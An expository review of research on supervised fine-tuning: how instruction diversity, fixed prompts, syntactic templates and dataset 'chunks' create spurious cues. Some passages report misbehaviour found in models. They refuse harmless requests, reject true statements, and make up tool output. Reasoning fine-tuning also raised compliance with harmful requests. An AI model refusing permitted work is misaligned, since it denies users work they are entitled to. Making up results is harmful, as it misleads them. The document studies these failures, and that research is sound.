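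| Total examples | IFEval, UltraInteract only | IFEval, with OpenOrca | Other benchmarks, UltraInteract only | Other benchmarks, with OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.6 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 40.1 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

The overall averages rose by 4.4 to 6.6 points, but most of the increase came from IFEval. On the other benchmarks the gain was less than two points, and only 0.3 with the largest set. This breakdown is approximate because no fixed weighting of IFEval and the other benchmarks gives the published overall score in every row.

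It still weakens the claim that diversity matters more than quantity. The mixed set of 20,000 examples had a higher overall average than 80,000 examples of UltraInteract, 44.9 to 41.7, but without IFEval the larger set scored higher, 51.6 to 49.0. Replacing OpenOrca with Alpaca in the mixed set brought its score without IFEval to 51.5, almost level with the larger set. Training on the mixed data clearly helped the model learn to follow explicit constraints, which training on a large collection of maths and coding problems did not. On the other benchmarks, mixing had a small effect, and too much could lower scores. Adding 20,000 Alpaca examples to 40,000 from UltraInteract gave 47.9 on those benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for UltraInteract alone.

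### Variety in the answers

Fine-tuning computes its loss only on the responses, so varying them might matter more than varying the instructions. Li and colleagues compared the two. Besides varying instructions in the three ways described earlier, they varied the topics, descriptive tags and mid-frequency tokens of the responses. They drew every training set from the same 117,000 instructions, for which Nemotron had written new responses. The table gives the change in score from the least to the most diverse set, estimated from fitted lines.

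| What they varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens of instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Tokens of responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Token variety in the responses had the largest effect, and it was the only kind of variety whose benefit grew with the size of the dataset. Li and colleagues therefore urge developers to diversify responses as well as instructions. But the advantage of responses is specific to vocabulary. Varied topics and tags helped more in the instructions than in the responses at all three dataset sizes, although the difference for tags was tiny at the last size.

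Average response length correlated with the score at 0.73, more strongly than any other measure they tried, so longer responses could explain part of that advantage. But token variety had the same effect when they kept responses to about 500 tokens. Nemotron also judged the finished models and might have favoured answers like its own, but the trend held with two other judge models and on MMLU and LiveBench, which score answers without a judge. Li and colleagues report these checks in their extended version.

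It is less clear why the method works. Varying whole words instead of tokens brought no clear benefit, which Li and colleagues attribute to a mismatch with the units the model uses. Yet when they used Llama 2's tokens to select training data for Llama 3, which divides text differently, scores still improved, though less steadily.

These results do not contradict the string experiments, because Li and colleagues measured the general quality of answers to typical chatbot requests, while the string experiments measured whether a model applied a new rule correctly. The string experiments also cannot separate the effect of varied instructions from that of varied responses, because every new rule brings a new replacement, which then appears in the answer. Researchers could separate the two by increasing the number of search patterns while drawing the replacements from a small fixed set.

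Varied responses would not necessarily weaken a cue either. In the "Please" example, the word would still predict a summary however much the summaries differed in vocabulary.

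## Sokoban and a card game: fine-tuning with one fixed prompt

In the string-rewriting experiments, models needed hundreds of rules before they could follow new ones. Developers who fine-tune a model for one task often use only one instruction. The model may then do the task well but fail when the prompt states a different rule. Researchers disagree about whether this failure comes from supervised fine-tuning itself or from the use of one fixed prompt.

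### The case against supervised fine-tuning

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure to the training method. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, using one rule for each. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task V-IRL, the model learned to move by compass direction and was then tested on directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

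After initial SFT, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation for each. The table shows percentage success rates under the new rules. For navigation, the rates are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
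| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT clearly did damage, but the gains from reinforcement learning were modest in the card game. They also depended on feedback from a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. In the text version, reinforcement learning added 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 points with one. It also could not restore performance under the new rule if the starting model had already had too much SFT.

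### The fake test

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blamed the fixed prompt instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The Sokoban training data consisted of 3,981 positions on a 6 × 6 grid with one box, each with a correct next move (up, down, left or right).

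For testing, Lin and colleagues renamed the moves without making the puzzles harder. One version used numbers, one used letters, and one used an arbitrary mixture in which * meant up, & meant down, 1 meant left and M meant right. The prompt always explained the new names. In the card game, they changed the value of the face cards from 10 to 5 or 7.

After training with the fixed prompt, Qwen solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. It may have misunderstood the new names or ignored them, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

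The fake test separates these explanations. Its prompt has instructions to use numbers for the moves, but the game still accepts only the original words. A model that answers "1" as instructed therefore fails, and it can succeed only by ignoring the new names and answering with words like "up". Qwen solved 0.93 of the puzzles, so it could still play almost as well as before and was using the old words despite the prompt.

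Early in training, however, most of the models' answers used the permitted names, and success with renamed moves rose briefly before collapsing. The models could lose this ability under the SFT loss because reading the list of moves does not help predict the answer when the list is the same in every prompt. The data were too narrow to penalise a model for ignoring the list, which, unlike "Please" in the earlier example, was not a misleading cue.

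A high score on the fake test is strong evidence that a model ignores the instruction, but a low score is harder to interpret. In the card game, Qwen's success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.23 when face cards were worth 5, yet it scored only 0.01 on the fake test. Qwen was not simply treating face cards as 10, so the fixed-prompt explanation does not fully account for its drop. The explanation fits Llama much better, because Llama scored 0 with the new values and 0.68 on the fake test.

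### Random names for the moves

Lin and colleagues then trained new models on examples that named the moves with four random words. The words changed from example to example, and each prompt defined them.

| Model and training prompts | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, random names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
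| Llama, fixed | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, random names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

The models now used the names in the prompt but did slightly worse on ordinary puzzles. In the card game, training on several sets of face-card values raised the success rate when face cards were worth 5 from 0.23 to 0.71 for Qwen and from 0 to 0.64 for Llama.

Giving "up" a new name changes the correct answer, so a model that doesn't read the list cannot know what to write. A model can ignore a paraphrase and still be right, because the answer stays the same. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) had already used this principle. It replaced the labels in 22 datasets with arbitrary symbols, so that models had to work out their meaning from the examples in the prompt. On some datasets, this restored the ability to follow examples with swapped labels, which instruction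 tuning had removed.

The distinction also explains how fixed-prompt training can appear to make models more robust. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models with one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their ranking scores varied across ten paraphrases of that instruction. For models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training reduced the standard deviation by 54% to 71%. At 8 billion parameters there was no reliable change. But a model that ignored the instruction would also be stable under paraphrase, and Choi did not test changed rules.

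Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the original model's ability to read instructions without varying the prompts. They added a penalty for moving the parameters θ away from their original values:

L = L_SFT + α Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,original)²

With the strongest penalty, Llama scored between 0.48 and 0.67 on the renamed moves, but only 0.77 on ordinary puzzles. Random names gave better results on both.

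### Harder puzzles need something else

Learning to read the list of moves did not make the models better at planning. The next table adds puzzles with a 10 × 10 grid, two boxes, or both. It also includes models trained on answers with worked reasoning and models trained by reinforcement learning. The column for renamed moves shows the average of the three versions.

| Model and training | Original names | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
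|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed prompt | 0.98 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, random names | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, random names and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Llama, fixed prompt | 0.92 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Llama, random names | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
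| Llama, worked reasoning | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Llama, random names and reasoning | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Random names lowered five of the six scores on harder puzzles. On the hardest ones, Qwen's success rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09. Worked reasoning raised it to 0.28, but models trained on reasoning alone still partly depended on the old names. Llama, for example, still had a success rate of 0.32 in the fake test. Combining random names with reasoning gave the best or joint best result in every column.

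The card game shows the same limit more clearly. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures found by Chu and colleagues. But when they repeated the original test, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone gave success rates of only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. The training games contained no values above 10, so this test requires unfamiliar arithmetic as well as a new rule. Most of the improvement came from adding worked reasoning to the training answers, which alone raised both models to 0.86. Adding varied prompts as well raised them to 0.89. Perhaps writing out each card's value before calculating is enough to make a model use the new rule.

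All these scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because for each method Lin and colleagues reported the stage of training with the highest average on these same tests, excluding the fake test.

### Is supervised fine-tuning as good as reinforcement learning?

The combined method beat reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test and on all but one of the card tests. The exception was Llama with five cards instead of four, which scored 0.37 after reinforcement learning and 0.23 with the combined method.

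The comparison is weaker than these results suggest. Llama's reinforcement learning run solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. It had not learned the game well, so its failures on other versions are weak evidence of how well the method generalises. The Sokoban reward may be part of the reason, because it gave full marks only for the move in the reference solution, even if another move was just as good. Lin and colleagues also report no separate run that combined reinforcement learning with random names.

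The supervised method also depended on reinforcement learning. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B models on each game, then sampled 16 worked answers per prompt from those models and kept the correct ones for the supervised training. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to follow changed rules, but it doesn't show that SFT could replace reinforcement learning altogether.

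*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison on maths problems. Reinforcement learning usually trains on many attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses a single correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning raised the average score on 12 reasoning tasks outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one answer per problem did worse, but it caught up when trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. It did better still when 10% of the attempts came from a larger model. The bigger training sets covered more of the rare solution methods, so variety in the answers may explain part of the gain. But the other 90% came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, as in the Sokoban experiment.

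Developers often combine the two methods, using SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this sequence helps only under some conditions. It also notes that some methods appeared to beat this sequence only because of bugs in the training software.

### Renamed actions in software agents

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, face the same problem when a developer renames a tool. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents fine-tuned on records of successful runs. They replaced the action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols but kept the descriptions of what each action did.

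On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 14-billion-parameter AgentLM model scored 61.2 with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, without AgentLM's training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. However, GPT-5-mini, also without that training, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, and AgentLM's score did not drop on a database task. AgentLM's training covered several environments, but this task diversity did not prevent the drop on WebShop, presumably because each environment always used the same action names.

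Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. On a set of household tasks, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55.0 when the tasks used the original names. It lowered the score from 49.0 to 44.0 when synonyms replaced those names, and from 45.0 to 36.0 when symbols replaced them.

Varying tool names in training would probably help, but Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) argue in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that it only makes a model depend on several sets of tools instead of one. An agent may learn to handle renamed tools and still fail when a similar but worse tool appears in the list. Their method replaces tool names with neutral labels and shows the agent each task under two versions of the tool list. It also adds a loss term that penalises differences in how likely the agent is to choose equivalent tools. Unlike most consistency losses, this term compares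 choices of tool instead of the words of the answer, which have to change when the names do. Changes to the tools that were absent from training cut an ordinarily trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and the method recovered 10.5%. It also did better than varied tool lists alone on all three groups of new changes.

### Surrounding one task with other data

Lin and colleagues varied the task's prompts. *DELIA* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2024) does the same and also mixes in a large amount of unrelated data. In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned to answer in JSON, a structured data format, with at most 100 examples of the task. GPT-4 rephrased the task's instructions, and the researchers added as many as 52,000 general questions and answers.

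With 100 task examples, the method led the model to produce 96.0% of its outputs in the right format, compared with 59.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.8% before any fine-tuning. With 30 examples, the method made no difference. When Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell to 7.4% without rephrased instructions and 59.9% without general data.

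They conclude that the two kinds of variety work only together. However, 59.9% is also the exact result for ordinary fine-tuning, and in the translation experiments, the scores without general data are identical to the original model's. These results may not come from separate runs, in which case the effect of rephrasing alone remains unknown.

The translation gains are also less certain than they look. The paper reports improvements of 17% and 33% over ordinary fine-tuning for translation between English and Icelandic, but those percentages are relative to the model before fine-tuning. Based on the same scores, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning are 10% and 31%, and two tables list the scores under opposite translation directions.

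Zeng and colleagues explain their results by a "buffering effect". A model that already answers general questions well learns little from more of them. But if the task data start to pull it towards one fixed pattern, the general examples pull it back. This is plausible, but their mathematical argument for it fails. They write the model's output distribution as

q_θ = p′ + ε

where p′ is the distribution of the task data and ε is a small error. They then drop the gradient of ε, the term that describes how ε changes with the model's parameters, because ε is small. But p′ comes from fixed data and does not depend on the parameters at all, so the term they drop contains the whole effect of training.

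The JSON experiment also measured the format of the answers rather than whether the model followed a changed rule. Zeng and colleagues do give one example of the model doing so. They had introduced a new token as a name for the format, and the trained model used JSON when told to follow that format and ordinary text when told not to.

### When worked reasoning transfers

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, worked reasoning helped with harder versions of the same game. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked when it also helps with other subjects. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 maths problems with long answers written by Qwen3-32B. They compared this training data with the same problems in two other forms, and with reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent.

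| Training data | Maths | Programming | Science | Following explicit constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

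Training on reasoning about one simple game improved maths performance more than training on varied maths problems without the reasoning. The behaviours shown in the answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, mattered more here than the range of subjects.

Every maths prompt also ended with the same request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Yet this model became better at following explicit constraints, so a fixed instruction does not always cause the kind of harm seen in Sokoban. The maths problems varied widely, and the model still had to read them. However, InternLM2.5-20B's score on following constraints fell from 51.1 to 46.9.

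The gains depended on the length of training and on the model. After one pass through the data, maths improved, but several other scores barely moved or fell. After eight passes, most of those scores were above their starting point. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test.

For the same amount of training, repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Eight passes through all 20,000 gave 63.3%, but took eight times as much training.

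Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not claim that SFT is better in general, because they matched the number of updates but not the total computation, and SFT benefited from a larger model's answers.

Training on long reasoning also made all three main models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same answers without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. Ren and colleagues searched Qwen3-14B's responses to harmful requests for phrases that seem to justify complying, such as a remark that the purpose is educational. These phrases appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 6.3% before any fine-tuning. The figures count phrases in the model's reasoning, so they don't measure how often it gave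 harmful answers.

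## Sentence patterns and dataset formats that models mistake for meaning

A single fixed prompt is easy to notice, but developers of general assistants usually combine many datasets, which gives them hundreds of thousands of prompts on varied subjects. If each dataset has its own style, a model can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles and respond as that dataset taught it to, whatever the prompt means. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models link grammar to subject areas in this way. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in an open model back to particular datasets.

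### Grammar as a cue

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. If most training questions with this structure ask for a country, a model could learn to name a country whenever it sees the structure, without using the rest of the question. Shaib and colleagues open with an example of a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same structure.

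To create such a link on purpose, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a film's genre, and each relation had its own sentence pattern. The pattern for countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, which the model had to supply. They kept the wording this vague so that no single word would hint at the subject area.

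They tested the models with five versions of each prompt, shown here for the Paris question.

| Version | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Everything | Where is Paris located? |
| Synonym | Grammar and meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | Grammar | Where is Paris undefined? |
| Disfluent | Grammar, with random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

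They then swapped the patterns between areas, for example putting a place into the pattern for genres while still expecting its country as the answer. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' accuracy with each relation's own pattern and with a swapped one.

| Version | 1B, own | 1B, swapped | 7B, own | 7B, swapped | 13B, own | 13B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
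| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Swapping the patterns cut the smallest model's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42, and the largest model did no better. Larger models did handle paraphrases in the relation's own area better. Models that had only been pretrained before this experiment lost about as much accuracy, falling from 0.91–0.94 to 0.35–0.47.

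The disfluent prompts complicate the explanation because they have the same parts of speech as the originals, so a model that relied on grammar alone should have done equally well on them. None of the models, instruction-tuned or only pretrained, scored above 0.28. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment, that was true of the antonyms but not of the random words.

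The antonym prompts also kept some of the original's words as well as its grammar. For countries, the antonym version was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", which keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may therefore have learned a pattern of these small words instead of an abstract sequence of word classes. This antonym prompt also did not really reverse the meaning, since lacking a detachment is much the same as being attached.

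A larger problem is that the wording was so vague that only the sentence pattern indicated which fact the model should supply. The United Kingdom has a fundamental association with London, England and Europe. When Shaib and colleagues put the United Kingdom into the pattern for countries, OLMo answered "England", which they marked wrong because they expected "London". The model was arguably following the rule it had learned from its training data. The experiment shows that a model readily learns which kind of answer goes with which kind of sentence, and that this link can override the answer it would otherwise give. It is weaker evidence about prompts like the Paris question, where the wording makes clear what the user wants.

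### The same test on FLAN tasks

Shaib and colleagues next looked for this habit in finished models. They used tasks from FlanV2, the Flan 2022 mixture, in which each dataset has its own set of templates. The two main tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets and judging sentence pairs. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on them, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative.

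They did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they used its answers as a proxy. If a model answered an item correctly with a template, they counted that combination as in-domain, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then reworded the templates. The table gives accuracy with synonyms, first for in-domain and then for cross-domain combinations.

| Model | Tweet sentiment | Sentence pairs | News summaries | Common sense |
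|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.53, 0.36 | 0.33, 0.10 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.84, 0.81 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.53, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.81, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.64 |

The drop varies widely by task. GPT-4o lost 43 points on news summaries but 16 on common sense. Llama hardly changed, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorised answers. With antonyms, GPT-4o-mini did 23 points better on cross-domain news summaries than on in-domain ones.

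Some of the drop would appear even if the models had no such habit, because of how Shaib and colleagues formed the two groups. Suppose a model classifies half the tweets correctly 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, whatever the template. Two thirds of its correct answers would be for the easier tweets, but only a quarter of its wrong answers would be. A harmless rewording would then give an accuracy of 0.67 in-domain and 0.50 cross-domain. They dropped items that a model got right with every template, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

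The number of prompts also seems to have been small. Llama's four in-domain scores for tweets (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from as few as six prompts.

The results don't clearly show that the models rely on grammar either. By the researchers' own criteria, a model that relies on grammar should do well in-domain even with antonyms and random words. OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 and 0.15 on these versions of the tweet task, which looks more like reliance on familiar words. GPT-4o did better on in-domain sentence pairs with random words (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44), which fits neither explanation. The models did misread some prompts badly. When asked what the attitude of a tweet was not, GPT-4o-mini replied that it was positive, the label for the original question. But a tweet followed by a list of sentiment labels is enough to suggest the usual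 task, whatever the grammar of the question.

The scoring method can also affect such comparisons. Shaib and colleagues scored each written answer by looking for the correct label in it. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning seemed to make Qwen3-8B more sensitive to wording when the model wrote its answers freely, but not when the test compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. Formatting errors do not explain the difference, because more than 99.8% of the free answers contained a valid label.

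Shaib and colleagues also report that links between sentence patterns and subject areas can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

They recommend more syntactic diversity within each subject area as a remedy, but they did not train a model on such data, and Zewe confirms that they left remedies for future work. A direct test would train models on the same facts with one, several or many patterns per relation. The prompts would also have to name the relation in words. Otherwise, once the patterns no longer revealed the relation, a model could not determine which fact to supply.

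### Datasets assembled in chunks

Murray and colleagues studied the same kind of problem in whole datasets. They use "chunk" for a dataset built for one purpose, such as teaching a model to write code or to correct false premises. The examples in a chunk show the intended behaviour but rarely show when the model shouldn't use it. The examples also share features that nobody meant to teach, such as formal vocabulary or a certain layout, and a model may treat these as signs that the behaviour is wanted.

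Murray and colleagues looked for such links in Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published all of the model's training data. The supervised fine-tuning set has about 940,000 examples from many sources.

| Feature of the prompt | Source in the training data | Unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate words such as "elucidate" | "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Answering language questions with code |
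| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics | 23% of prompts in one maths dataset, 0.07% in the other maths datasets | Calling sympy, a Python tool that the model cannot run |
| The layout of data-extraction tasks | Tasks that ask for answers such as "YES" or "No" | Answering reasoning problems without working them out |
| A question about who made an AI model | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity | Saying that Ai2 made other companies' models |

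Two of these links lowered test scores. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the tool's output. When they put 1,500 logic problems into the layout of the extraction tasks, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed on the same problems, so the new layout had not simply made them harder.

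Tülu 3's later training strengthened some of these unintended links and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. After supervised fine-tuning, its developers trained the model on preferred answers and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The links also appeared in the versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, though they were most consistent in the version with 8 billion.

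### Finding the failures and tracing them

Nobody can list every accidental link in advance, so Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for failures and another that looks for their source.

The search tool, SURF, starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as wrongly contradicting the user. It also has a long list of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five of these features. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour. SURF stores the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature a the weight

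w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

where sⱼ is the score of stored prompt j, and the last term is 1 if feature a was among the features Aⱼ used to write it and 0 otherwise. If formal vocabulary occurs in two stored prompts with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170. A feature that occurs in only one prompt, with a score of 70, has a weight of 70. The next round would use formal vocabulary about 2.4 times as often.

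TURF then traces a failure back to the training data. Beforehand, a language model describes every training prompt and every training answer with ten short phrases, and the tool groups similar descriptions of prompts. For each failure, it takes these steps:

1. It picks out the features of the bad answer that make it a failure, such as unrequested code.
2. It finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that are most similar.
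3. It counts which prompt features occur most often with those answers.
4. It reports the most frequent one that the failing prompt also has.

For the unwanted code, this feature was elaborate vocabulary, with 831 matches out of 1,000. This count shows a correlation, but not whether the data caused the behaviour. Murray and colleagues tested that for two behaviours by changing the data and training again.

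SURF also works on models whose training data are secret. Murray and colleagues ran it on leading models from late 2025 and on Tülu 3. The table shows the percentage of each search's 75 prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Unnecessary code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
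| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

These percentages measure how well the search succeeded, not how often users encounter such failures. The search took its prompt features from Tülu 3's own training data, which may be one reason it found so many failures in that model. But the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the best prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. Most average failure rates were still in the tens of per cent.

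In an especially clear failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear rule of grammar or formatting that explained these differences. They also did not trace the failure to any training data, so the idea that a chunk caused it rests only on an analogy with Tülu 3.

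### Rejecting true statements

Tülu 3 behaved similarly, and in this case the researchers could find the source. One of its training datasets, coconot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is to say that they didn't. But Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. Every training question in this form had a false premise, so the form alone predicted a denial.

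Murray and colleagues varied the number of these false-premise questions in the training data, along with the number of counterexamples, in which the premise was true and the model answered the question. Using fewer false-premise questions made the models less likely to reject true facts, and so did adding counterexamples. Even the models trained on the fewest false-premise questions rejected over 90% of false claims, so the reduction did little damage to the intended behaviour.

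Removing examples weakens the training signal to answer this form of question with a denial, while adding counterexamples makes the form a poor predictor of the right answer. If true and false premises are equally common, a model that relied only on the form could do no better than assign denial a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss for each example. A model that used its knowledge of who invented what could avoid nearly all of this loss.

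The models rejected fewer true facts when the researchers kept only the questions about inventions and removed the rest of coconot. The other prompts had apparently made the models more willing to contradict users in general, so balancing one kind of question solves only part of the problem.

A second experiment examined a behaviour with a simpler cause and a more complete solution. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". Its training data contains more than 100,000 such problems, and 93% of their answers include the phrase. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it. When Murray and colleagues mixed examples with and without it, how often the models used it depended on the mixture. The prompts gave no reason to use the phrase in one answer and not in another, so the counterexamples could only make it rarer. In the questions about inventions,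 the truth of the premise gave the models a better cue.

Developers can have a language model write counterexamples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this for sentence pairs like those in SNLI. The method finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label, then has a model rewrite the first sentence of pairs that contain them so that the correct label changes. Each phrase then occurs about equally often with conflicting labels.

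The text before a prompt also affects the habit. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true statements when the researchers put other exchanges before the question, even when the assistant in those exchanges rejected false ones. They suggest that the model had learned this form of question only as the start of a conversation. Anthropic's published system prompts also made Claude models fail much less often, but did not eliminate the failures. Finished products may therefore fail less often than models tested with bare prompts.

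### When removing data does not help

Removing the responsible examples works less well for broader habits. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours, including using bold type, leaning liberal in politics and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

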